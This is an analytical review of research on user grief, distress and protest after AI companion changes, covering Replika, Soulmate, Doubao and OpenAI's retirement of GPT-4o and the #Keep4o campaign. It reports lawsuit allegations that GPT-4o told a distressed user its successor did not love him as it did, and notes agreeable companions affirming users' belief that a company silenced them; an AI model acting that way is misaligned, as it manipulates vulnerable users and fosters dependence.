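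Soulmate's users often worked out with their companions how to handle the app's approaching shutdown. Many did not accept that the companion had to end with the app, and most coped by saving its persona so that they could recreate it on another platform.

People can therefore mourn a companion without first deciding that it has become someone else. Identity discontinuity helps explain why users grieve for a companion that still replies, but grief after a shutdown needs no such explanation. Banks collected the answers within days of the shutdown, so they are better evidence of how users understood the loss than of how long it affected them.

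### Who changed it, and can it change back?

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied why people react so differently to similar changes. They gathered posts from five Reddit forums about chatbots and AI relationships, and a language model flagged 86,551 of them as possibly describing an ending or major disruption. In a test on 500 posts, 27 of the 68 that the model flagged were false alarms, so 86,551 is not a count of lost companions. The researchers then read about 800 posts in six rounds, using grounded theory, which builds categories from the material instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They stopped when new posts no longer added anything to the categories.

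Many users saw the companion as separate from the platform and the model running it. One wrote that they had "started on GPT" and that the companion was now "running in Kindroid", a companion app. Another complained that the chatbot kept slipping out of character, as if the ordinary model had interrupted the companion. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, also found that users' ideas about their companions depend partly on how much agency they think the companion has and how much autonomy the platform allows it.

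This separation lets users blame the company and stay loyal to the companion. One person wrote that an upgrade to Claude, Anthropic's model, had destroyed their "AI soulmate", as if something had possessed her and kept her from speaking as herself. Others described companions trapped behind a safety layer. Users who thought this way tended to look for ways around the restrictions because they believed the companion they loved was still there and needed rescuing.

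A companion's own replies can reinforce this belief. In the study of 29 Replika users, one woman said the restrictions had hurt her companion too and that he had complained about them. Models trained to be agreeable are likely to agree with a user's account of events, so someone who asks a companion whether the company has silenced it may well get a yes.

Some users believe that their original companion still exists behind the filter, and whether they are right depends on the change. If a platform sends some messages to a more cautious model, the original model still exists and may answer the next message. If the company has replaced the model, the original may be gone. Replika users who hoped for a reversal were right, even though the chief executive had told them the filters would stay. This gives users some reason to doubt a company that calls a change permanent.

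Users who believed they could undo a change often tried repeatedly to do so. They copied chat logs, character descriptions and saved memories into a new conversation or another service, hoping to transfer what some called the companion's "essence". One user managed to "partially 'reincarnate'" a companion on Google's Gemini. These transfers are often only partial because a different model now writes the replies.

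For some users, the attempts themselves became distressing. One user kept archives of conversations, letters and shared adventures and repeatedly fed them back in, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". The user described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain". Such a cycle is hard to leave, perhaps partly because the results vary. An occasional reply that sounds right, like Butterworth's glimpses of the old Lily Rose, can make it seem that one more attempt might work.

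People who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over. A small minority thought the companion was the model. One of them had "an entire AI family" on GPT-4o and reasoned that the companions on a newer model would have the family's memories but would be different beings, because each version was "literally a different neural network". That view is technically well informed, but it makes the loss final as soon as the company withdraws the model.

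Sometimes the chatbot appeared to end the relationship. When users saw this as the companion's own decision, they rarely discussed trying to reverse it, but when they thought a filter had forced the breakup, they looked for a fix. The chatbot's words might be identical in both cases. Many of these users seem to have respected a refusal more when they attributed it to the companion than when they attributed it to the company.

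Users who treated the chatbot as a tool reacted less strongly. One typical user asked whether the problem was "just happening to me" or affected everyone, and another called a fault annoying. These users wanted the service to work again and were more willing to consider alternatives. Users who gave the companion a personal name, called it "he" or "she" and described it as a partner more often wrote about heartbreak. This association is partly a result of the method, because the researchers judged both human-likeness and emotional intensity from the language of the same posts, and someone who writes "soulmate" is already using emotional language.

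Some people ended the relationship themselves. One set strict rules against returning to the chat, sending a last message or looking for a replacement character, and kept to them despite wanting to break them. This person also stressed that it was important not to go through it alone. Another user credited a companion with helping them realise they were transgender and come out in everyday life, then left to live that life more fully, although leaving still hurt.

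Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who chose to end the relationship seemed better able to move on, partly because they knew who had caused the ending. But people who decide to leave may already have been readier to do so, and those who soon returned may never have written a farewell post. The finding therefore does not show that people forced to give up a companion would have coped better if the company had let them end the relationship themselves. It is still one reason the researchers propose explicit endings that leave users some control.

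### Grief without a clear ending or recognition

The psychologist Pauline Boss uses the term "ambiguous loss" for a loss that has no clear ending because the missing person is partly still there. In dementia, for example, someone can be physically present while their family feels the person they knew has gone. There may be no funeral or other event where others acknowledge the family's loss.

The concept fits the Replika episode closely. Butterworth could open the app and find the same named companion, but could not tell whether the old personality would ever return. De Freitas and colleagues use the concept to explain why users might mourn a companion that still answers them, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues use it to explain the repeated repairs. A person who does not know whether something has ended struggles to decide whether to grieve or keep trying. Soulmate's closing date removed much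 of this uncertainty, although recreating a companion could bring it back if the copy was only partly convincing.

Kenneth Doka's term "disenfranchised grief" means grief that other people do not recognise as legitimate. Butterworth said the worst part was the isolation, and asked how he could tell anyone around him that he was grieving. His wife had tolerated the relationship because she did not take it seriously, so turning to her would have been awkward. Banks warns that if others dismiss such losses, people may grieve deeply without support.

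Online forums can provide some of the missing recognition. Butterworth met a woman in California who was mourning her own chatbot, and they began texting and role-playing together. He said they were reassuring each other that they were not crazy.

### Where the comparison with bereavement fails

The most obvious difference from a death is that a company can sometimes bring a companion back. Replika users who switched to the earlier version got back something close to what they had lost, and one man in the 29-person study said he and his companion were now "living on top of the world again". Restoration can end the grief, but the possibility of it also gives people a reason to keep trying when nothing they do is likely to work.

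Grief for a companion is also mixed with a consumer dispute. Replika users had paid for a product that the company then took away, and hundreds of posts mentioned refunds. Some of their anger would make sense even if they had felt no grief. People bereaved by medical negligence may also be angry with an institution, but unlike Replika users, they cannot petition it to reverse the loss.

In some respects, the change is more like a breakup than a death. The companion can still reply and turn the user down, and several of the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied describe a breakup. But a former partner has chosen to leave for their own reasons, whereas the companion may have changed because a company altered a filter.

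The relationship was also less mutual than most human ones. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) compared interactions with chatbots to the features that researchers use to define close relationships. Chatbots can influence people's feelings and behaviour, sometimes over years, but users mostly influence only what the chatbot says. Chatbots have no tangible needs for users to meet, and almost all they do together is talk. A widow may have to reorganise her whole life after losing someone who cooked, helped to raise the children and depended on her. A Replika user does not lose that practical help or dependence, even if the couple had role-played it.

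This limits what the user has lost, but it does not make the grief insincere. Smith and colleagues point out that people form attachments to celebrities and fictional characters who cannot return their feelings. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which television viewers reacted to a favourite character's departure as if they had lost a friend. An AI companion also replies to the user, and may have done so daily for years. A user can know that the companion is software, as one man in the 29-person study said he did, and still find the emotional connection real.

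## What happens to users' distress after a sudden change

The Replika and Soulmate studies each followed one event, so they don't show whether such grief is typical. To find a more general answer, Do and colleagues analysed 19 of the 30 disruptions they had compiled, choosing those with a clear start date and enough discussion on Reddit. For each one, they measured how the language in the affected forums changed.

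### Measuring distress in seven million posts

The data consist of about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums devoted to the platforms, written between 90 days before each change and 14 days after it. The researchers calculated the share of posts each day that automatic classifiers labelled as expressing anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The labels are based on words and short phrases typical of forums such as r/anxiety and r/SuicideWatch. For grief, the researchers used a list of words from bereavement forums and scored the words on valence (how positive they are) and activation (how emotionally charged they are).

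Distress on Reddit can rise for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as a week of bad news. The team therefore collected posts from three control forums over the same dates. They used r/movies to track the general mood, r/mentalhealth to track outside events that affect mental health, and r/alexa to track talk about a conversational technology not mainly for companionship.

Their model, an interrupted time series, uses the period before the change to predict what would have happened without it. In simplified form, the expected level of, say, anxious language on a given day is:

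*baseline + (trend × day) + background + jump + (change in slope × days since the change)*

The baseline is the forum's usual level, and the trend is how that level was already changing. The background term adjusts for changes in the control forums. The last two terms apply only from the day of the change. The jump is the sudden rise or fall on that day, and the change in slope shows whether the level then rises or falls relative to the earlier trend. If anxious posts had been increasing slowly for three months, the model would project that increase forward and count only the excess as a jump.

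A single model estimates a separate jump for each of the 19 events. It pulls estimates based on little data towards the average, so one noisy forum cannot dominate the result.

### The average jump

Three kinds of distress increased at the time of the change. The table shows each increase for an event with average scores on the four risk factors described below. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies within the interval shown.

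| Expression in posts | Jump in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| Anxiety | 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |

The interval for suicidal expression includes zero, and those for anxiety and stress only just exclude it. Do and colleagues still counted the rise in suicidal expression as a finding because they used a different test, keeping as many effects as they could while expecting no more than 5% of them to point in the wrong direction. By the same test, grief language became more emotionally charged, although that interval also includes zero. Depression and loneliness showed no clear average jump.

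The odds of suicidal expression are the number of posts that contain it divided by the number that don't. The study does not report how common it normally was, but if it appeared in 20 of every 1,000 posts, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 22, and the ends of the interval correspond to about 20 and 25. The forums for a typical event had very roughly 3,600 posts and comments a day, so under this assumption the average rise would mean about eight more such posts each day.

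This change is much smaller than the one in Replika's forums, where the share of posts mentioning a mental health concern rose about fivefold in early 2023. The two studies measured different things, but Replika's case was probably extreme.

### What made the reaction worse

Events varied widely around this average. To explain why, Do and colleagues rated each event as high or low on four risk factors. They used only information available by the time of the change, so that a company could rate its own plans the same way.

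Relational discontinuity is the loss or sharp restriction of something users relied on to keep up the relationship. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering scored low because users still had the same model, while the model's later removal scored high. Population vulnerability means the change directly affected a group known in advance to be at risk, such as children. A communication deficit means users could not find out beforehand what would change and when. A transition-support deficit means the company gave no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. Soulmate announced its closure a week ahead but offered no such help, so it scored low on communication deficit and high on transition-support deficit.

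| Risk factor | Events rated high, of 30 | Clearest differences in the immediate jump |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | 22 | Odds of suicidal expression 45.6% higher (interval 10% to 91%); loneliness 35.2% higher (3% to 77%) |
| Transition-support deficit | 22 | Odds of loneliness 49.2% higher (7% to 108%) |
| Communication deficit | 20 | None |
| Population vulnerability | 9 | None |

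These percentages compare the jump after high-rated events with the jump after low-rated ones, with other factors held equal, so 45.6% is not the rise in suicidal expression after a severe change. If high-discontinuity cases were as common among the 19 events as in the full list of 30, the estimates imply that suicidal expression rose by roughly 23% after high-discontinuity events and fell by roughly 15% after the others. Starting from the assumed 20 posts in 1,000, that would be about 25 after a severe change and 17 after a mild one.

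Stress and depression also rose more after high-discontinuity events, by 12.3% and 9.7%, and depression rose 7.7% more after events without transition support, but all three intervals include zero. Only eight events on the full list scored low on discontinuity, and only eight on lack of support, so each comparison has at most eight low-scoring events among the 19 analysed. The direction of the two main effects is fairly well supported, but their size is very uncertain.

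Poor communication made no clear difference on the day of the event. Depression then rose by about 1.4% a day compared with events the company had explained in advance, but the intervals for both estimates include zero. The lack of an immediate effect is surprising because, in an experiment by Kim and colleagues that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI conversation ended. The model may be poorly suited to detecting the benefit of notice, since it allows only one start date per event and people who receive a warning may be upset when they read it.

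The result for population vulnerability is weak evidence of whether vulnerable users suffer more. The researchers rated an event high on vulnerability only if it targeted an identifiable group, so a lonely or depressed adult on a general app counted as part of an ordinary population. Some of the groups that did count are also unlikely to post on Reddit, such as the children aged five to ten for whom the companion robot Moxie was designed.

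After high-discontinuity events, the words people used in connection with grief became more positive, which seems to contradict the other results. The increase was a little over half of the measure's ordinary variation, but the interval includes zero, so there may have been no real increase. If there was one, farewells may explain it. Someone who writes that a companion was kind and beautiful and that they will always love her is describing a painful loss in positive words, and a method that scores single words will pick up the affection. Fond memories similarly raised the count of joyful posts in Replika's forums. After events without transition support, grief language became more negative, but that interval also includes zero.

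### Whether the distress fades

On average, stress began to fall after the initial jump, by about 0.4% a day compared with the earlier trend. At that rate, the increase would disappear in about 15 days, slightly longer than the study's follow-up after each event. The extra loneliness after events without transition support fell faster, by 3.8% a day, and would be gone in about ten days. Anxiety fell faster after high-discontinuity events than after low-discontinuity ones. Suicidal expression, the most serious outcome, showed no clear change in slope, so there is no good evidence that it faded within two weeks.

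Smith and colleagues report that for close to a month after Replika removed erotic role-play, negative posts remained more common than before the change, so two weeks is too short to establish how long distress lasts.

A decline in distressed posts may also mean that distressed people have stopped posting. *After the lights go out* (Ling and Zou, 2026) examines the closure of a feature that let users of Doubao, a Chinese AI service, build their own agents. The company announced the closure on 4 July 2026 and carried it out on 15 July. Of 692 accounts on the social network Weibo that discussed it between those dates, only 114 did so again in the following 12 days. On average, 35.0% of the earlier posts from accounts that stopped discussing it contained language of companionship and farewell, compared with 26.3% for accounts that continued. If people mourning a companion on Reddit behave similarly,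 a forum's average mood could improve without anyone in it feeling better.

The Doubao case also shows that much of the reaction to a change can come before it happens. Ling and Zou found 2,699 relevant posts in the 11 days between announcement and closure and 2,622 in the 12 days that followed. They did not measure distress, but they found that accounts that used more relational language before the closure talked more about saving records and rebuilding agents after it. If the 114 accounts are typical, the people most attached to an agent are the most likely to keep trying to recover it.

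### From posts to people

Do and colleagues measured forums rather than individuals, and a forum's language can change because different people are using it. Replika's forums had about four times as many posts a day after the 2023 change. If many of the newcomers usually posted only when upset, the share of distressed posts would rise even if regular members felt no worse. Many additional technical complaints would lower that share, which could explain why suicidal expression may have fallen after milder changes.

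The classifiers add another uncertainty. They had reached about 90% accuracy in earlier tests, but if 20 of 1,000 posts were genuine cases, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in ten of the rest would produce about 98 false alarms. A constant rate of false alarms would not create a jump. But people whose companion changes may write that the company "killed" her or that they cannot live without her, and classifiers trained on r/SuicideWatch could misclassify some of these posts as suicidal. Some of the people who write them may be in danger, but the classifiers cannot identify which ones or diagnose anyone.

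The list of events overrepresents changes that provoked a backlash, so the average jump in distress is probably larger than it would be across all platform changes. But the same selection should make the effect of relational discontinuity look smaller than it is, because low-discontinuity events qualified only if they provoked a bad reaction, whereas a complete shutdown would have qualified even if users had taken it calmly.

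The model does not include the reason for a change, which is its main gap for the debate about protective interventions. It therefore cannot show whether users suffer more when a company restricts a companion to protect them than when it does so to save money. In the full list of 30 events, at least 11 of the 15 changes made for safety or regulatory reasons scored high on relational discontinuity, as did at least eight of the 11 made for commercial or organisational reasons, compared with at most two of the five made for product development. Safety rules and business decisions thus seem about equally likely to take away something a relationship depends on, and ordinary upgrades less likely.

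De Freitas describes a direct comparison between Replika's removal of erotic role-play, which was at least partly protective, and OpenAI's switch to GPT-5, which was a product upgrade. Replika's change provoked more sadness, more language suggesting poor mental health and more talk of total loss. This fits the idea that protective restrictions cause more distress than other changes, but the two cases also differed in almost every other way. For instance, Replika is sold as a companion, and the change made it reject users who had a romantic relationship with it. Two events are too few to tell which of the differences mattered.

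### The event or the user's interpretation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues seem to disagree with rating events at all. They saw people react very differently to similar updates, and concluded that how users explained a change to themselves, "rather than event characteristics", shaped how they felt and what they did.

The two studies are compatible because they explain different kinds of variation. Do and colleagues compared average distress across events without knowing what individual users believed, while Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared individual accounts and did not measure whether some events cause more distress overall. A shutdown could cause more grief than a slow update even if some users were barely affected by the shutdown and others mourned after the update. Events may also affect distress partly through how users interpret them, since a user is more likely to decide that a companion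 is gone when the company has removed the model.

The comparison that De Freitas describes provides some evidence for both influences. Replika's change provoked stronger reactions than GPT-5 did, but with both products, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. The phrase "rather than event characteristics" therefore goes further than a study of about 800 posts can support. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that a company could predict an individual's reaction from a checklist of risk factors.

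### Fourteen studies of loss and dependence

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez et al., September 2026) is a systematic review of research on what happens when people lose an AI companion or a company alters it. Of the 1,450 records the researchers found in four databases, 14 studies met their criteria. They conclude that separation distress, depressive symptoms, isolation and grief may accompany such losses and changes, but that the evidence does not establish a causal link.

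The review is less informative about sudden changes than its title suggests. It classifies three of its 14 studies as concerning ordinary use or an imagined loss. One of these surveyed companion users and analyzed 28,951 online film reviews, and the review lists the films *Her* and *M3GAN* as part of that study's subject. The review classifies another study as concerning an actual disruption, but that study did not recruit people whose companion had been shut down. It surveyed 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. About half of the social chatbot users reported missing the chatbot after several days, but only 15.9% of the sample had ever used a companion chatbot.

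Alcívar Ponce and colleagues rated 13 of the studies as high in quality. The ratings reflect how well each study used its own method, so even a highly rated interview study cannot show how common a reaction is. The evidence of distress in these studies came mostly from what users told interviewers or wrote online, which researchers sorted into themes, not from clinical diagnoses or standard psychiatric scales. The review included only open-access articles, so it may have missed relevant work.

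The review's strongest evidence on an actual loss includes Banks's study of 58 Soulmate users and a Norwegian study based on repeated interviews with 25 Replika users. In the Norwegian study, updates and faults damaged people's trust in the companion and led some to give up the relationship. Together with the Reddit results, these studies suggest that the distress extends beyond a few people in one forum. But much of the evidence concerns Replika, and the review does not estimate how many users suffer serious or lasting harm.

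### Harm to individuals

Individual cases can show how severe a reaction may be, but the effect of losing a companion is often hard to separate from the effect of having had it. 404 Media's *'Tell Everyone'* reports on Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. According to the website Intelligibberish's (2026) account of the lawsuits against OpenAI, Gordon was distraught when the company briefly removed GPT-4o that August. After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, the model allegedly told Gordon that it had "felt the break" and that its successor did not love him as it did.

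If that account is accurate, the removal distressed Gordon, but he died after he regained access to the model, and the plaintiffs blame the model rather than its withdrawal. Opponents of abrupt removals could cite his reaction in August, while people who think OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o offline could cite what happened after he regained access. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and they cannot show what would have happened if the model had stayed offline.

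Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, says that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. The Decoder reports that he began to cry when he learned that OpenAI would retire the model. This is evidence of acute distress and of a serious reason for it, but not of lasting harm.

A return of symptoms after treatment ends would be a more familiar warning sign in medicine. Kelly and colleagues write that some people's depression came back after they abruptly lost access to Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot that had reduced their symptoms over two weeks. They cite a single study, and a two-week trial is weak evidence for what happens after it ends. Even if some people did relapse, their depression may have returned on its own, or the benefit may never have been durable. A relapse would count against withdrawing the chatbot only if the loss of useful support caused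 it.

### What removal might prevent or improve

Reddit posts are much better evidence of a removal's harms than of its benefits. Someone who is miserable after losing a companion may write about it in the app's forum that evening, but someone who gradually starts seeing friends again has little reason to return and report it, and the improvement might take months. A death that a restriction prevented would not appear in the data.

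There are some signs that a disruption can help. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues found studies in which it led users to put more time into human relationships. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) examined two Reddit forums, one on the dangers of AI and one on chatbot addiction. Of the posts it categorised, 12.9% were mainly about relapse, recovery and support. In one post, a socially isolated person who had been dependent on AI for about a year said a disturbing reply from the chatbot might be a turning point. But people in an addiction forum already want to stop, so their experience is a poor guide to how unwilling users would respond to a ban.

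The closest experimental evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block more than 30 services. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also interacted with more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was slightly larger, at 0.16 standard deviations, although about three in ten participants did not answer the final survey.

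Giving up AI did not significantly change participants' emotional state or general well-being. Describing their social lives during two weeks without it, 41.5% of abstainers reported an improvement, 42.3% little or no change and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. People who had held an account for longer benefited more, but heavier daily users did not.

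These results weaken the claim that losing access to a chatbot is harmful in itself, but they provide much less evidence about losing a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. Participants had chosen to stop and knew exactly when they could start again, whereas a user whose companion disappears usually has neither advantage.

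In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a more relevant group for longer, surveying 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbot intensively, sought companionship from it or confided in it at the start tended to still do so a year later, and this continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Spending less time with people in person accounted for much of the association. This fits the idea that companions displace human contact, but the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as well-being. People who had become unhappy might instead have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbot.

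By the second survey, 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues recorded their use as zero and did not separately analyse how their lives had changed. Even a separate analysis might not show what happens to people who lose a chatbot they still want, because they may fare very differently from people who lose interest in one.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compares the psychological safety of different generations of GPT models, including GPT-4o. Such a comparison can show whether a replacement model responds more safely to someone in crisis. To find out whether the replacement also leaves people better off, researchers would have to follow users for months, including those who leave the platform.

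## The removal of GPT-4o and how protest against it formed

When Replika removed erotic role-play, many users complained in forums and asked for refunds. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT led to a more organised protest. The campaign, known as #Keep4o, was still going in October 2026, fourteen months after the first removal and eight months after the final one.

### Two removals

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Most users had no warning and could no longer choose the old model. During the launch presentation, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

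Complaints filled ChatGPT's main Reddit forum almost at once, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some people had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others had lost something that had helped them through depression. By Sunday 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said GPT-4o would return and admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people used in their work was a mistake. Only paying subscribers got it back. Altman told them OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

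This first removal was a product decision. Wu notes that on 26 August OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, but by then it had already restored the old model.

Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). In late September, OpenAI confirmed that its safety routing could override a user's choice of GPT-4o, which gave campaigners a second complaint. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

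OpenAI justified the removal by saying that newer models now had the warmth, creative support and adjustable tone that GPT-4o's supporters had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not cite safety. In the same notice, OpenAI promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy" replies and said it was still working on a version of ChatGPT for adults.

Safety is still a plausible motive for the removal, though no published statement by OpenAI confirms it. The company was facing lawsuits over GPT-4o's effect on users, and in November a member of its technical staff had called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. But OpenAI kept the model available through its API, which lets developers use it in their own software. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could also keep using it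 inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Keeping it available would be odd if OpenAI's main worry were danger, although few people probably seek companionship through an employer's account.

OpenAI is also removing GPT-4o from its API. It scheduled the earliest version for withdrawal on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date for GPT-4o itself.

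### Attachment, work and lost choice

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the most detailed study of the first protest. Lai collected public English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all the posts, drew up ten categories based on them, and then each labelled every post separately. A post could fit several categories or none.

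About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% expressed practical reliance on it, and 6% expressed both. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another described losing a creative partner in a business.

The 13% figure probably overstates how many people were protesting about work. Lai's definition of practical reliance includes feeling valued and understood by the model, and judging by the category counts, most of these posts seem to have been about that. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were about productivity or automating tasks.

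Users who were attached to GPT-4o and users who relied on it for work both objected to having no say in its removal. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai suspected that this shared objection had turned separate grievances into a collective claim about rights. To test this, Lai used a program that searched each post for listed words and phrases about lost choice and graded them, from sudden change ("without warning") through having no option ("can't choose") to force ("forced", "dictated"). The program also searched for words about rights, such as "democracy" and "consent", and about relationships, such as "grief" and "friend".

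| Strongest language about lost choice | Posts | With rights language | With relationship language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a sudden change | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| No option to choose | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Force | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that mentioned lost choice were 1.85 times as likely as other posts to use rights language (95% interval 1.28 to 2.68), but they were not clearly more likely to use relationship language. Lai considers this consistent with reactance, the urge to resist when people feel a freedom is being taken away.

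Nearly all of the difference comes from the last row, where 16 of 31 posts used rights language. Most of these people had lost the same model in the same way, so the study compares how they described the loss, not how much they lost. Someone who already thinks about technology in terms of rights may be quicker to say that OpenAI forced the change on them. Some posts may also have counted on both measures because of a single phrase. Lai kept the word lists separate, but "removed without consent" is an example of force language and "consent" is an example of rights language.

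The lists also missed most of the posts they were meant to find. They flagged about 80 for lost choice, roughly a tenth of those that the human readers had marked. Judging by Lai's accuracy figures, the readers saw some loss of choice in about 45% of all posts. That is probably better evidence that choice mattered to the protesters than the statistical link is, because the link depends on 31 posts.

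Repeating the comparison using the readers' own labels would be a stronger test, but it still could not show that losing a choice caused anyone to protest. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, so the habits of a few people could have shifted any of these results.

### Japanese and English reactions

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, more than 90% of them from X. Naito and a language model labelled the posts independently, and Naito settled the disagreements. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of how OpenAI ran the service.

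Naito explains the gap with a theory from cultural psychology that people in Japan tend to define themselves through relationships and people in Western countries more as individuals, but the study did not test this. Someone who posts a joke may be as upset as someone who posts a farewell, and a search for "4o" may have reached different communities in the two languages. Strong attachment also appeared among Chinese-language users. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a blog article, quotes someone who cried and laughed when the model came back.

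Naito also argues that attachment shortens the time a company has to change a model for safety reasons without a backlash. This worry is reasonable and fits Replika's experience. But 150 posts from two days can only show that many people were attached, not whether they would have accepted the same change a year earlier.

### What the campaign came to demand

Wu followed the hashtag for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, the most common reason was trust and the continuity of the relationship, at 37%, while 29% cited users' rights and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement.

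The demands were less personal. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42% they wanted access to the model kept or restored. Users asked for more control over which model they used in a fifth of these posts, and objected to descriptions of users as addicted, deluded or fake in 13%. Only 1% included a request for compensation or a similar remedy.

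So people who mainly valued a relationship often ended up arguing about how a company should behave. That fits Lai's account, but the exact percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, labelled the posts, and Wu had so far checked only the labels for reasons, on 200 posts. Three months earlier, the campaign had also published its own analysis of a collection of exactly the same size, so Wu's data may not be independent of the campaign.

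### How campaigners applied pressure

The main petition opened in April 2025, before the first removal, and had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to 量子位. Another petition, in February 2026, asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could preserve and study the model. It had attracted only 472 signatures.

Three days before the final removal, the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike" unless OpenAI restored access, released the weights and apologised. Some users posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions, but these can't show how many people left or whether OpenAI noticed the lost income.

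Campaigners also gathered personal accounts in an online archive. The 4o Resonance Library's *How many people has GPT-4o transformed?* listed 722 accounts at one point, and the total later passed 1,300. Contributors include teachers, writers and researchers, and many describe help with writing, anxiety or running a business. A few credit the model with much more, including one who says five years of irritable bowel syndrome cleared up after two weeks of using it.

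The movement also appealed to officials. In its press release, it called on the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate banking committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving consumers. Its members prepared a survey for the justice departments of California and Delaware.

Other actions were closer to mourning. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with several hundred paper cranes. For the model's second birthday in May, supporters paid for a video on a screen in Times Square, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI replaced GPT-4o but some users still refuse to let it die* (2026).

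*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users making their own substitutes before the February deadline. Yet alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify. Lai's explanation is that people who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o could not move it elsewhere, so protest was their only option. This is probably true of many campaigners, but the hashtag also overrepresents them, because users who had moved a companion to another service, as some did in the forums Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied, had less reason to keep posting under it.

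Protesters asked for less as OpenAI kept to its decision. In May 2026, the #Keep4o Community (2026) proposed an extra subscription for access to an unchanged GPT-4o, with a daily limit. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported in October that OpenAI had not responded.

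### The campaign's own survey

The campaign relies heavily on the *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025), which eventually had 645 respondents. The campaign reports that 65% of the respondents with disabilities used GPT-4o as a significant or essential aid. Among those with relevant conditions who had tried alternatives, 95% said no other model could replace it. Three quarters of users said their human relationships had improved while they had stable access to it.

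Duchesne and Xu write as advocates, and they disclose that both are active in the campaign and use GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. Their respondents volunteered for what they call a community survey. People who had moved to GPT-5 without difficulty, or whom GPT-4o had harmed, had little reason to take part. The results therefore cannot show what share of GPT-4o's users, or of its disabled users, depended on it.

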